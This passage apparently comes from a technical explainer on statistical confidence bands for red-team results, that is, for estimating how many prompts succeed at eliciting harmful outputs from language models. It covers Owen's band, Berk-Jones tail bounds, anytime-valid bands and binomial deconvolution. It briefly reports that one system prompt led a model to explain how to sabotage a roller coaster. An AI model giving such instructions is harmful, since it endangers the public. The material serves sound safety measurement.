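The share of prompts above a threshold t is 1 − F(t), so its limits are one minus the upper curve and one minus the lower curve. The pointwise intervals in the table use the Wilson formula.

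| Threshold t | Tested prompts with p above t | Pointwise interval | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 15.0% to 26.1% | 10.4% to 29.6% |
| 0.10 | 8% | 5.0% to 12.6% | 0% to 17.6% |
| 0.50 | 4% | 2.0% to 7.7% | 0% to 13.6% |
| 0.90 | 0% | 0% to 1.9% | 0% to 9.6% |

The reader in the first section who picked the 10% threshold after seeing the data can use the band's limits in that row, but not the pointwise interval.

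The lower limits of zero are too low. Eight of the tested prompts have p = 0.80, so the share of prompts in the source with p above one half cannot be zero. The band still includes zero because it subtracts the same 9.6 points from every observed share. The next section describes bands that avoid this by narrowing towards the ends of the distribution.

Reading the band horizontally gives estimates and confidence limits for quantiles. The 90th percentile of p is the smallest t for which F(t) is at least 0.90. Its lower limit is where the upper curve reaches 0.90, and its upper limit is where the lower curve reaches 0.90. In the example, the estimate is 0.02 and the limits are 0.02 and 0.80. For the 95th percentile, the upper limit is 1, because the lower curve stays at or below 0.904 until t = 1. With 200 prompts, no percentile above about the 90th has a useful upper limit.

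More data does not always narrow the limits on a quantile. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a quantity that is equally likely to be 1 or 2. Its median is 1 by the usual definition, but the upper limit stays at 2 for any sample size, because the median would be 2 if the value 1 were even slightly less likely. The same would happen with the 90th percentile if exactly 90% of prompts had p = 0 and the rest had p = 0.80. The share of prompts above a threshold does not have this problem and is often safer to report.

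Because the mean is the area above the curve, the largest mean the band allows is the area above the lower curve:

0.296 × 0.02 + 0.176 × 0.12 + 0.136 × 0.66 + 0.096 × 0.20 = 0.136.

The smallest mean harm rate the band allows is the area above the upper curve. That curve is at 0.896 until t = 0.02 and at 1 afterwards, so the area is 0.104 × 0.02 = 0.002. The band therefore puts the mean harm rate on new prompts between 0.2% and 13.6%. The interval in the previous section, which used the variance of the observed rates, was narrower, at 1.8% to 6.2%, so it is better for a tester who wants only the mean.

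A tester may also want the average p among the most vulnerable tenth of prompts. In the sample, the 20 prompts in this group have an average of 0.38. For the source, the band puts the average between 0.02 and 0.99, a range so wide that it is hardly informative.

All these readings hold simultaneously with 95% confidence, because every one is correct if D is at most e. If D is larger, some may be wrong. Budde and colleagues, who estimate properties of simulated systems, stress that a tester need not divide the 5% among the different quantities. Separate intervals for the mean, two quantiles and four shares would each need a confidence level above 99% to guarantee the same joint coverage.

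### A sample size chosen for one proportion

Freenor and colleagues, whose 384 attacks mostly had success rates near zero, took their sample size from the standard formula for one proportion:

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² = 384.16.

With that many attacks, the estimated average success rate has a margin of error of at most 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. The formula uses 0.5, the least favourable value, so the actual margin for the average should be smaller. The same 5-point maximum would apply to the share of attacks above one threshold chosen beforehand.

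But Freenor and colleagues wanted the shape of the whole distribution, which they used to find pairs of similar attacks with very different success rates. With 384 attacks, the 95% band around that distribution is plus or minus 6.9 points. Narrowing it to plus or minus 5 points would have taken 738 attacks.

They ran each attack 50 times because of computing costs. Running each one 384 times would have taken 147,456 runs instead of 19,200, and they report that the estimated rates had practically stopped changing by 50. The extra runs could not have narrowed the 6.9-point band, because its width depends only on the number of attacks. Running 738 attacks 26 times each would have narrowed the band to 5 points with about the same total number of runs, but the rates for individual attacks would have been noisier.

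They also suggest modelling the distribution as a mixture of beta distributions, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1, with one component for each peak in the data. This gives a smooth curve and can be more precise than the band if the model is right. The band doesn't require such a model, so it can also be used to check one. If a fitted curve leaves the band at any point, it is hard to reconcile with the data.

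### Adding prompts after looking

A tester can look at one band as often as they like, but the guarantee fails if they add more prompts because of what they saw and compute a new band with the same formula. Each band alone misses F in at most 5% of tests. The chance that at least one band in a series misses F is higher, and a tester who stops as soon as the result looks interesting is more likely to stop at a band that misses F.

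If a tester checks a pointwise 95% interval for one proportion after each of five equal batches, the chance that at least one check misses the true value is about 14%. With ten batches it is about 19%. *Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to best-arm identification and A/B testing* (Howard and Ramdas, 2019) shows that if the test never ends and the margins shrink in proportion to 1/√m, as those of the ordinary band do, the limits for a quantile will at some point exclude the true value with probability 1, at least where F is continuous. A tester who kept checking could therefore eventually appear to refute a true claim about a system.

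A tester who plans a small number of looks in advance can correct for them by raising the confidence of each band. With five looks, if each band has 99% confidence, the chance that any of them misses is at most 5%. This widens each band by 20%, to 11.5 points for 200 prompts.

An anytime-valid band removes the need for a plan. Its curves contain F at every threshold and after every number of prompts, all with one probability of at least 95%. The tester can stop whenever they like, for any reason, or resume a test that seemed finished. Howard and Ramdas give a formula for its half-width at 95% confidence:

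0.85 √[(ln ln(em) + 8.12)/m],

where e here is the base of the natural logarithm, 2.718. For 200 prompts the half-width is 19 points, and for 1,000 it is 8.6. Both are about twice the half-width of the ordinary band, and the ratio grows only very slowly with m. A tester would need about 800 prompts to match the precision of an ordinary band with 200.

Clerico, Flynn and Rebeschini (2025), in *Uniform mean estimation for monotonic processes*, build an anytime-valid band from a betting game. Suppose someone proposes a value for F(t) at one threshold t. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets on whether each new prompt's p will be at most t, at odds that are fair if the proposed value is right. If it is right, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20, so a tester can reject the value if that happens. This bound covers the whole game, so the rejection is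 valid whenever the tester stops. To cover all thresholds at once, Clerico and colleagues require somewhat higher winnings before rejecting a value and use the fact that F never decreases.

In their simulations with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 observations, the betting band was much narrower than Howard and Ramdas's constant-width band where F is close to 0 or 1, but slightly wider in the middle of the distribution for the larger samples. The betting band suits red teaming better because most harmful prompts of interest are in the upper tail.

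Both methods still assume independent draws from one source, but human attackers write each prompt after seeing how earlier ones did. Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026), in *Anytime Valid Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions*, allow each observation to depend on earlier ones in any way. Each new prompt then has its own distribution given the test so far, and the band now covers the average of these distributions. If a team improves as it goes, this average describes the test up to that point and may differ from what the team would produce next.

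The width of their band depends on how finely the observed rates have divided the scale around a threshold. At the start, the scale is a single interval. A prompt with a new value of p splits the interval in which it falls, and N counts how many times this has happened to the interval around t. The margin at t is at most

N/m + λ/8 + [N ln 2 + ln 40]/(λm),

where λ is a constant that the tester chooses in advance. The 200-prompt example has only four different rates, so N is at most 4 everywhere. With λ = 0.5 the margin is at most 14.7 points, compared with 9.6 for the ordinary band. But with λ fixed, the margin can never fall below λ/8, here 6.25 points, so Hultberg and colleagues combine bands for many values of λ.

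If the prompts come independently from a continuous F, N grows only with the logarithm of m, and the band keeps narrowing. Trends in the data make N grow faster. Suppose an attacker refines one template so that every version works slightly better than the last. Each new rate is the highest so far and splits the top interval again, so N at high thresholds equals m. The band then gives no useful upper limit on the share of highly successful prompts, however many the attacker has tried.

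## Narrowing the band among the most vulnerable prompts

Suppose none of 200 tested prompts has a success probability above 0.5. The one-sided band from the previous section still allows up to 8.7% of prompts in the source to exceed 0.5. If the share really were 8.7%, the chance of drawing 200 prompts without finding one would be 0.913^200, or about one in 80 million. An exact pointwise bound is 1.5%, the share s for which (1 − s)^200 = 0.05.

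The band is this loose because its constant width has to be large enough for the middle of the distribution, where the observed and true shares tend to differ most. Moscovich, Nadler and Spiegelman (2013) point out in *On the exact Berk-Jones statistics and their p-value calculation* that large differences in the middle can hide smaller but statistically more significant ones in the tails.

The bands in this section use the exact distribution of the share, or a close bound on it, to judge how surprising each gap is. Dividing each gap by its standard deviation, √[F(1 − F)/m], is simpler and works well where the share is roughly normally distributed. Near 0 or 1, however, the distribution is heavily skewed, so the standard deviation doesn't reliably show which gaps are surprising.

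### Berk and Jones's statistic and Owen's band

Berk and Jones proposed in 1979 to measure the gap at each threshold by

K(F̂, F) = F̂ ln(F̂/F) + (1 − F̂) ln[(1 − F̂)/(1 − F)].

This quantity is zero when F̂ equals F. The chance that a sample share lands at least as far from F as F̂, on the same side, is at most exp(−mK). Two gaps with the same K are therefore about equally unlikely, even if one is ten points wide in the middle and the other is two points wide near the end.

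Owen turned the statistic into a band in 1995. At each threshold, the band contains every value of F for which mK(F̂, F) is at most a critical value κ. To find κ, a tester generates m uniform random numbers, computes the largest mK over all thresholds, repeats both steps many times and takes the 95th percentile of the results. This calculation doesn't use the test data, so one value of κ works for every test with the same m.

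For 200 prompts, κ is about 5.5. If no tested prompt is above a threshold, F̂ is 1 and K is −ln F, so F must be at least exp(−5.5/200) to lie within the band. At most 2.7% of the source can then be above the threshold. Replacing 5.5 with 3.0 in the same formula gives the exact pointwise bound.

The table applies Owen's band to the 200-prompt example, again treating the observed rates as exact. Both bands are two-sided.

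| Threshold t | Tested prompts with p above t | Constant-width band | Owen's band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10.4% to 29.6% | 11.8% to 30.4% |
| 0.10 | 8% | 0% to 17.6% | 3.1% to 15.9% |
| 0.50 | 4% | 0% to 13.6% | 0.9% to 10.3% |
| 0.90 | 0% | 0% to 9.6% | 0% to 2.7% |

The lower limits in the second and third rows are now above zero, but Owen's band is wider in the middle of the distribution. Where F̂ is 0.5, it extends 11.6 points either way instead of 9.6. This is usually worth it because few red-team results have half the prompts on each side of an interesting threshold.

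### Giving every prompt the same chance of a miss

Learned-Miller and DeStefano used a more direct method in 2008. It sorts the tested prompts by p, from least to most vulnerable. If F is continuous, its value at the i-th prompt follows the Beta distribution with parameters i and m + 1 − i, the same distribution as the i-th smallest of m uniform random numbers. An interval that contains most of this distribution is a pointwise confidence interval for F at that prompt. The band uses the same miss probability for all m intervals, chosen so that all of them contain the true values of F in 95% of samples. Between prompts, the bounds follow from the fact that F never decreases.

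Suppose a tester tries ten prompts and wants only lower limits on F, which are upper limits on the share of more vulnerable prompts. If each of the ten limits has a 1.25% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 7.4%. Lowering the individual chance to 0.8% reduces the joint chance to 5%. The limit at the most vulnerable prompt is then the x for which x^10 = 0.008, or 0.617, so at most 38.3% of the source is more vulnerable than all ten tested prompts. The other limits come from the corresponding Beta distributions.

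| Tested prompts above the threshold | Upper limit on the share above it, equal-chance band | Same limit, exact constant-width band |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 38% | 37% |
| 1 of 10 | 52% | 47% |
| 3 of 10 | 71% | 67% |
| 5 of 10 | 86% | 87% |
| 7 of 10 | 96% | 100% |

With ten prompts, the equal-chance band is no improvement among the most vulnerable ones. The constant-width limit there already has a 1% chance of being wrong, slightly more than the 0.8% in the equal-chance band, so the equal-chance band can't be narrower. With 200 prompts, the constant-width limit at the same place has about a one in 80 million chance of being wrong, so nearly all of its margin is unnecessary. Lourie and colleagues also expect the advantage to disappear in the smallest samples.

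Learned-Miller and DeStefano found the individual miss probability by trial and error, simulating thousands of bands at each attempt. Lourie and colleagues replaced this with a single simulation. For each simulated sample, they measure how extreme each of the m values is under its own Beta distribution and record the most extreme result. The 95th percentile of these results gives the critical value. They also recommend the shortest interval that contains the required probability, because it makes the band narrower than an interval that leaves equal probability on both sides.

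The equal-chance band is closely related to Owen's. In 1979, Berk and Jones defined a statistic based on exact Beta probabilities and another, which uses K, as an approximation that was easier to compute. The approximation became known as the Berk-Jones statistic. Moscovich and colleagues show that several later researchers reinvented the exact version. They also argue that modern computers make the approximation unnecessary, and give a method for the one-sided version whose running time grows with the square of m.

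### Recovering some precision in the middle

*Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions* (Dümbgen and Wellner, 2014) identifies a possible weakness in treating every prompt alike. The values of F at neighbouring prompts are strongly correlated near the middle of the sorted list, so they tend to be wrong together, but the correlation is much weaker near the ends. The most extreme result in a sample therefore tends to come from one of the ends, which raises the critical value for the whole band.

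Their solution is to let the allowed value of mK depend on the position. Roughly, the limit at a point where the distribution function equals t is

C(t) + νD(t) + κ,

where C(t) = ln ln[e/(4t(1 − t))], D(t) = ln[1 + C(t)²], e is 2.718 and ν is a constant chosen in advance. Both C and D are zero at t = 0.5 and grow very slowly towards the ends. With the extra allowance there, κ itself can be smaller, which narrows the middle. The tester again finds κ by simulation with uniform random numbers.

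Dümbgen and Wellner ran 40,000 simulations and got a κ of 4.25 for 500 observations and ν = 1.1, compared with 5.66 for Owen's band. The constant-width band has a half-width of 6.0 percentage points. These values give the following limits on the share of prompts above a threshold.

| Tested prompts above the threshold | Constant width | Owen | Dümbgen and Wellner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 500 | 0% to 6.0% | 0% to 1.1% | 0% to 2.2% |
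| 20 of 500 | 0% to 10.0% | 1.7% to 7.7% | 1.6% to 8.1% |
| 250 of 500 | 44.0% to 56.0% | 42.5% to 57.5% | 43.4% to 56.6% |

In theory, Dümbgen and Wellner's newer band is at least as good as Owen's everywhere and far better in the middle, but they acknowledge that this takes enormous samples. With up to 10,000 observations, their limits at the extreme ends were still 1.5 to 2 times as far from the observed share as Owen's. *Inference for quantile-parametrized families via CDF confidence bands* (2025) calls their band the "more complex but optimal alternative" to the constant-width band, but "optimal" here refers to how fast the width shrinks as samples grow. Owen's band is tighter for a red team that has a few hundred prompts and is interested in the rare ones that work.

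No method can do much better above the highest observed value. Dümbgen and Wellner adapt an argument by Bahadur and Savage to show that, with m prompts, a 95% band valid for every F can limit the share of prompts above that value to less than c/m in at most a fraction 0.05 × (1 − c/m)^(−m) of tests. With 200 prompts and c = 2, the limit can be below 1% in at most 37% of tests.

All these derivations assume that F is continuous, but many prompts may share the same p, especially zero. Sarkar and Kuchibhotla (2023), in *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction*, prove that the Dümbgen-Wellner band remains valid when F has jumps, although it may then be wider than necessary. Lourie and colleagues leave open whether the equal-chance band also remains valid. Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*, prove that its lower curve, which limits the share of vulnerable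 prompts, does.

### From a lower curve to the worst tenth

Snell and colleagues wanted guarantees about the inputs on which a model does worst. They gave each input a loss, a number that is higher when the model's output is worse, and estimated the distribution of losses. If the loss of a prompt is its success probability, this distribution is F.

Two measures of the upper tail come from finance. Value-at-risk at level 0.9 is the 90th percentile of the loss. Conditional value-at-risk at the same level is the mean loss over the worst tenth of inputs, or in general

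CVaR(β) = [1/(1 − β)] × ∫ Q(q) dq, integrated from q = β to 1,

where Q(q) is the quantile of the loss at level q. The second measure takes account of how bad the losses beyond the percentile are, which the first ignores.

A curve L that is at or below F everywhere gives upper limits on both the quantiles of F and their averages. At least as many prompts exceed any threshold under L as under F, so every quantile of L is at least as high as the same quantile of F, and so is any average of quantiles. Snell and colleagues compute L at each observed loss and hold it constant until the next. They assign all the remaining probability to the largest possible loss, because the data give no information beyond the highest observed loss.

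In the 200-prompt example, the lower curve of Owen's band allows 2.7% of the source to have p above 0.80. In the worst case those prompts have p = 1. The curve also allows slightly more than a tenth of the source to have p above 0.14, so the rest of the worst tenth can all have p = 0.80. The upper limit on the mean over the worst tenth is therefore

(0.027 × 1 + 0.073 × 0.80)/0.10 = 0.85.

The upper curve gives a lower limit of 0.12. The constant-width band put the same quantity between 0.02 and 0.99. That band also gave no useful upper limit for the 95th percentile of p, which is now between 0.02 and 0.80. The limits on the mean over all prompts narrow from 0.2%–13.6% to 1.2%–9.9%.

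A tester interested only in the tail can narrow the band there further. Snell and colleagues use the exact one-sided Berk-Jones statistic, which checks F at every observed loss. Their truncated version leaves out the lower observations that do not affect the limits above a chosen percentile, and so allocates the whole 5% error probability to the remaining ones. A second version also leaves out observations above an upper percentile. The tester has to choose the range before seeing the data, and gets no guarantees outside it.

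### Tests on image and text classifiers

Snell and colleagues tested the method mainly on MS-COCO, a collection of photographs that each contain objects from up to 80 categories. A neural network scored every category for each photograph and reported the categories that scored above a cut-off. The loss combined missed objects and false labels. In each of 1,000 trials, the researchers used 500 photographs to compute guarantees for 500 possible cut-offs, chose the cut-off with the best guarantee and measured its loss on another 1,500 photographs. To make the guarantees hold for all the cut-offs at once, they divided the 5% error probability by 500.

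| Quantity | Guarantee, constant width | Guarantee, Berk-Jones | Guarantee, truncated Berk-Jones | Loss on other photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.142 | 0.088 | not tested | 0.05 |
| 90th percentile | 0.287 | 0.179 | not tested | 0.13 to 0.15 |
| Average of the 85th to 95th percentiles | 0.581 | 0.189 | 0.182 | 0.14 |
| Mean over the worst tenth | 0.971 | 0.453 | 0.419 | 0.21 to 0.23 |

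The guarantees are average upper limits over the trials, and the last column gives a range where different methods led to different cut-offs. For the worst tenth, the constant-width guarantee of 0.971 is practically useless because the loss cannot exceed 1. Berk-Jones halves it and truncation lowers it slightly further, but even the best guarantee is twice the actual loss, partly because the guarantees have to cover 500 cut-offs.

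A tester who needs only one number still has better options than a confidence band. A method designed for the mean gave a guaranteed bound of 0.055, and a pointwise method gave a guaranteed bound of 0.166 on the 90th percentile.

The researchers also counted how often the guarantees failed, using a fixed cut-off on two other collections: small images and online comments labelled by emotion. The Berk-Jones lower curves, truncated or not, were too high somewhere in 2.0% to 4.3% of trials, within the permitted 5%. Limits on the specific tail measures failed in at most 0.5% of trials, since a curve can be wrong at one point without making an average over many points wrong.

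Choosing a system by its average performance can leave poor results in the tail. On the emotion data, the cut-off with the lowest guaranteed mean (0.147) had a guarantee of 0.700 for the worst tail. Choosing the cut-off for the tail instead lowered the tail guarantee to 0.570 but raised the guaranteed mean to 0.241. A developer who compares two safety filters by harm rate alone could likewise choose the one with the worse tail.

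### Tests on language models

Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024) applied these bounds to language models in *Prompt Risk Control*. "Prompt" in the title mostly refers to system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any user's message. The sampled inputs are the users' requests.

In their main experiment, Zollo and colleagues imagined a company choosing among 20 system prompts for a chatbot. The model was Flan-T5-XXL, which has 11.3 billion parameters and is far weaker than current chatbots. The requests came from a public Anthropic dataset used to train models to be helpful and harmless. One program scored the toxicity of each answer from 0 to 1, and another scored its helpfulness. The company required 95% confidence that the 92.5th percentile of toxicity was at most 0.05. Zollo and colleagues used 3,500 requests and a Berk-Jones bound to find the system prompts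 that met this condition, then chose the most helpful one.

The system prompt with the highest average helpfulness overall failed the condition, and its 92.5th percentile was also above the 0.05 limit on new requests. The answer at that percentile told a user how to sabotage a roller coaster. The system prompt that passed stayed below the limit, and the model refused the same request when given that prompt. The two prompts were nearly identical, both asking for a friendly chatbot that shares knowledge, so a developer could hardly have predicted the difference by reading them.

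The toxicity program scored only the answer, not the request. It could give a low score to a politely worded answer that contained dangerous instructions, and the bound would then be correct for toxicity but misleading about harm.

In two further experiments, Zollo and colleagues chose different measures for different purposes. For a programming model, they used 500 problems to bound the share on which all ten attempts failed the tests. This share is a mean, so bounding it does not require a band. For a model that summarised patients' questions, they used 500 questions to bound the Gini coefficient, which measures how unequally losses fall across inputs. In a separate test on news summaries, the model's typical loss was 0.80 to 0.85, and the limits on its tail were too close to 1 to be useful. They also bounded median toxicity on red-team requests, which required an extra correction because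 the scored requests came from a different population.

### A loss is not always a success probability

Both frameworks bound the distribution of one loss per input. That distribution is the distribution of p only if each input's loss is its success probability. In the chatbot experiment, the model did not choose words at random, so a repeated request would have received the same answer. If harm means a toxicity score above some limit, each request then has p = 0 or p = 1, and one attempt shows which. Most chatbots do vary their answers, so the loss from a single attempt depends partly on chance.

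In both systems with a 4% harm rate, testing each prompt once gives a loss of 1 (a harmful answer) for 4% of prompts and 0 for the rest, so the mean loss over the worst tenth is 0.4. The mean p over the most vulnerable tenth of prompts is also 0.4 in the all-or-nothing system, but it is 0.04 in the uniform system, where every prompt has p = 0.04. The worst tenth of losses in the uniform system comes from prompts that happened to produce a harmful answer on their one attempt, plus some that did not. A guarantee that the mean loss over the worst tenth is at most 0.5 would be valid for both systems but would give little information about how vulnerable the prompts in the uniform system are.

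Repeated attempts reduce the problem but don't remove it. With 50 attempts per prompt, the natural loss is the observed success rate, so the bands in this section cover the distribution of observed rates. That distribution is more spread out than F because, by chance, some prompts' observed rates are above their true p and others are below it.

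## Correcting for rates estimated from a few attempts

Because observed rates are noisy, a band computed from them can be centered on the wrong curve. Suppose a tester tries each prompt ten times in the uniform system, where every prompt has p = 0.04. About 66% of the prompts will never succeed, 28% will succeed once, for an observed rate of 10%, and 6% will have an observed rate of 20% or more. No prompt can have an observed rate of 4% with ten attempts. The observed curve therefore starts at 0.66, whereas F is 0 below t = 0.04 and 1 from there on.

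Testing more prompts only narrows the band around the wrong curve, because the band is valid for the distribution of observed rates, which isn't F. At t = 0, where the true value is 0, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov band would run from about 0.57 to 0.76 with 200 prompts and from 0.65 to 0.68 with 10,000. Observed rates are also misleading at the upper end, where about six of 1,000 prompts would have an observed rate of 30% or more, although none has p above 4%.

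Making 50 attempts per prompt reduces the noise, but estimates near zero are still noisy. A prompt with success probability p fails 50 times in a row with probability (1 − p)^50, which is 5% when p = 0.058. If a prompt has no successes in 50 attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on p is therefore 5.8%. In the 200-prompt example, this bound applies to 160 of the prompts.

### A quick correction

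One remedy is to replace each observed rate with an upper confidence limit that is at or above the prompt's p with probability at least 0.95. On average, at least 95% of the prompts in the source with p above a given threshold will then have limits above it too. So the share of prompts with p above the threshold is at most the expected share of limits above it, divided by 0.95.

In the example, the limit is 5.8% for a prompt that never succeeded and 9.1% for one that succeeded once. The other 16 prompts, or 8%, have limits above 10%. The one-sided band for 200 prompts adds 8.7 points for sampling error, so with 95% confidence at most (0.08 + 0.087)/0.95 = 17.6% of the source has p above 0.10. This bound holds at all thresholds at once, but it is useless below 5.8% because every prompt's limit is above the threshold.

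*Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves* (Lin, Wang and Iyengar, 2025) uses this idea to measure how far language models' simulated survey answers are from real people's. Its version allows a different number of answers for each question, and a higher confidence level for questions with more answers.

### Fitting the counts

A better correction uses the full set of counts. Statisticians call the problem deconvolution, which means recovering a distribution from noisy measurements of draws from it. The method has four steps.

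1. For each k from 1 to n, compute T_k, the share of prompts that succeeded at least k times.
2. Put a band around these shares. If the prompts are a random sample from the source, so are their counts, and the half-width e = 1.358/√m covers every k at once.
3. Take a candidate distribution G and compute the shares it predicts. A prompt with success probability p succeeds at least k times in n attempts with probability P_k(p), which comes from the binomial formula. The predicted share is the average of P_k(p) over G. Keep G if this is within e of T_k for every k.
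4. Find the smallest and largest values of the target, such as the share of prompts with p of at least one half, among all the candidates that remain.

The true F passes step 3 in at least 95% of tests. Whenever it does, the step 4 interval for any target contains that target's true value. A tester who repeats step 4 for every threshold therefore gets a simultaneous band for F.

There are infinitely many candidates, but a computer doesn't have to try them one by one. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into a fine grid of values p₁, p₂, … and let w_j be the share of prompts that a candidate puts at p_j. The weights must be non-negative, add up to 1 and satisfy

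T_k − e ≤ w₁P_k(p₁) + w₂P_k(p₂) + … ≤ T_k + e for every k.

The target is the sum of the weights at grid points at or above one half. Both the target and the constraints are linear in the weights, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

The case with two attempts per prompt can be solved by hand. Suppose a tester tries 10,000 prompts twice each, and 9,000 never succeed, 400 succeed once and 600 succeed both times. Then T₁ is 10% and T₂ is 6%. A prompt with success rate p succeeds twice with probability p², so if we ignore sampling error, the average of p² is 6%. The average of p is the harm rate, (400 + 1,200)/20,000 = 8%.

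Many distributions fit these figures exactly. In one, 10.7% of prompts have p = 0.75 and the rest never succeed. In another, 5.3% always succeed, 10.7% have p = 0.25 and the rest never succeed. The share of prompts with p of at least 0.5 is twice as large in the first as in the second.

Two inequalities give the full range for the share of prompts with p of at least 0.5. The expression 3p − 2p² is at least 1 when p is between 0.5 and 1, and is never negative, so its average, 3 × 8% − 2 × 6% = 12%, is an upper limit on this share. The expression 2p² − p is never above 1, and is zero or less when p is below 0.5, so its average, 2 × 6% − 8% = 4%, is a lower limit. Some distributions with prompts at p = 0.5 reach the upper limit, and some with prompts just below 0.5 come arbitrarily close to the lower limit, so no method could narrow the range without more attempts per prompt or further assumptions.

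Sampling error widens the range. With 10,000 prompts, e is 1.4 points and the limits become 1.3% and 14.7%. With 1,000 prompts and the same shares, the limits would be 0% and 19%.

### The corrected band for 200 prompts

The table applies the four steps to the 200-prompt example, where n = 50 and e is 9.6 points.

| Threshold t | Share with p above t, band around observed rates | Same share, corrected band |
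|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.4% to 29.6% | 10.4% to 100% |
| 0.01 | 10.4% to 29.6% | 0% to 75% |
| 0.02 | 0% to 17.6% | 0% to 47% |
| 0.10 | 0% to 17.6% | 0% to 18.2% |
| 0.50 | 0% to 13.6% | 0% to 13.6% |
| 0.90 | 0% to 9.6% | 0% to 9.8% |

The correction changes almost nothing for success rates of 0.10 or higher. A prompt with p = 0.10 succeeds at least twice in 50 attempts with probability 0.97, so few such prompts end up among those with zero or one observed success. But a prompt with p = 0.02 has probability 0.36 of never succeeding in 50 attempts, so that group can include many of these prompts. Treating observed rates as exact, as the earlier sections did, was harmless for claims about highly vulnerable prompts but not for claims about prompts that rarely work.

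The same steps work with Owen's band instead of the constant-width band. At t = 0.50, the corrected limits would be 0.9% and 10.3%, the same as before the correction.

The correction widens the band more when many prompts have p near the threshold. Basu, Brill and Yekutieli (2023), in *Exact confidence intervals for the mixing distribution from binomial mixture distribution samples*, simulated 80 units with widely spread success probabilities and 20 attempts each. The true 40th percentile of p was 0.433. Their 95% upper limit on it was 0.47 when they used the true probabilities and 0.72 when they used only the counts. The limit from the counts is higher because their test has to allow for the possibility that 40% of units have p = 0 and all the others have p exactly at the limit being tested. About half of those others would then have observed rates at or below that limit by chance. Comparing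 the observed curve at one value with F at a slightly higher value reduced the limit to 0.668.

### Where the method came from

Ye traces the basic method to *An Empirical Bayes Procedure for Finding an Interval Estimate* (Lord and Cressie, 1971), a report for the Educational Testing Service. Lord and Cressie considered only binomial counts and wanted an interval for the average success probability among units with the same count. In a red-team test, that could be the average success probability of all the prompts with zero successes.

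In *Learning Populations of Parameters*, Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017) use a linear program to estimate the distribution itself. They first estimate the averages of p, p², p³ and so on up to p^n. For the average of p^k, they count the ways to choose k of a unit's successes, divide by the number of ways to choose k of its n attempts, and average this ratio over units. The program then finds a distribution whose averages are close to these estimates.

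They measured error by the area between the estimated curve and the true one. For observed rates, the worst-case error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, however many units there are. With enough units, their method reduces it to the order of 1/n, which is the best possible. The number of units needed can be very large, because their bound on the error from having finitely many units includes a factor of 3^n. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (2019) shows that choosing the distribution that makes the observed counts most likely gives the same accuracy. It also notes that matching averages fails once n is large compared with the logarithm of the number of units, because estimates of the high powers become too noisy.

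Tian and colleagues tested their program on 25,156 flights with at least 50 records each. Using only six or ten records per flight, they recovered nearly the same distribution of delay probabilities as the full records gave. They also used the program to test whether the chance of a male puppy differs between litters, with data from about 8,000 litters. The observed share of males varies a lot between litters, but the data were consistent with a probability of one half in every litter.

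These methods produce one best-fitting curve, and intervals built around it can be badly wrong. In *Bias-Aware Confidence Intervals for Empirical Bayes Analysis*, Ignatiadis and Wager (2019) simulated 10,000 measurements with normal rather than binomial noise, fitted a flexible family of distributions and computed standard 90% intervals from the fit. In one of two simulations, coverage was close to 0% for some quantities. The intervals accounted for random variation in the fitted curve but not for its systematic error, which was larger.

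In their 2022 published version, Ignatiadis and Wager generalized the four-step recipe and named it F-localization. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov band is one way to do the second step (*Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals*, 2025). They also developed AMARI (affine minimax Anderson-Rubin intervals), which gives an interval for one target chosen in advance. It finds a weighted average of the data that estimates the target well, computes the largest systematic error this average could have, and widens the interval accordingly. *Reasonable uncertainty* (2025), a study of methods for detecting discrimination in hiring, notes that F-localization can be overly conservative because it covers every target at once, and that intervals for a single target can be much shorter. AMARI's coverage guarantee holds only as the number of units grows without limit.

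### Ye's method for a fixed set

F-localization assumes that the units are a random sample from a wider population. Ye adapted it for a fixed set of units, where the target is the distribution of those units' own success probabilities. The units are mathematics problems and a success is a correct answer, so none of the results below are about harm.

On the benchmark where a model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, T_k is 0.5 for every k in every test, but an ordinary band still allows for the error from drawing new problems. Let V_k(G) be the average of P_k(p)[1 − P_k(p)] over a candidate G. If G were the distribution of the fixed set, the variance of m × T_k would be m × V_k(G). In a distribution that Ye fitted to real results with 128 attempts per problem, V_k was typically about 6% of the variance an ordinary band would use.

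Ye keeps a candidate G if, for every k in a list chosen beforehand,

|T_k − predicted share| ≤ √(2L × V_k(G)/m) + L/(3m),

where L is the natural logarithm of 40 times the number of values of k in the list, for 95% confidence. The default list has 30 or 31 values, which makes L about 7.1. Each candidate gets a margin based on its own variance, and Ye calls the method variance-adaptive. In the 200-prompt example, suppose every prompt's p equals its observed rate. Practically every prompt is then certain to be on one side or the other of 20 successes in 50, so V₂₀ is close to zero. The margin there is 1.2 points, compared with 9.6 for the ordinary band.

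The constraint contains a square root, which a linear program cannot handle directly, so Ye replaces it with straight lines that touch the curve from above. This loosens the constraint slightly. To cover values of p between grid points, Ye divides the range into small cells and uses the highest and lowest values of P_k in each. The program also includes facts that are certain, such as that a problem with at least one success cannot have p = 0.

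Ye's coverage theorem holds for any number of problems, any number of attempts and any set of success probabilities. With probability at least 95%, the intervals for all bounded targets simultaneously contain the true values for the fixed set of problems, even if the targets are chosen after seeing the data. The proof uses Bernstein's inequality, which bounds the error of a sum of independent variables in terms of its variance. Ye applies the inequality to each T_k in both directions and divides the 5% chance of error among the resulting bounds.

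The main target in Ye's tests is the average of min(p/δ, 1) across problems, with δ equal to 0.01, 0.02 or 0.05. A problem counts as 1 if its p is at least δ and as p/δ if it is lower, so the target is a softened version of the share of problems with p above zero. Ye simulated five distributions with 250 to 4,000 problems and 32 to 512 attempts per problem, which gave 135 combinations including the three values of δ.

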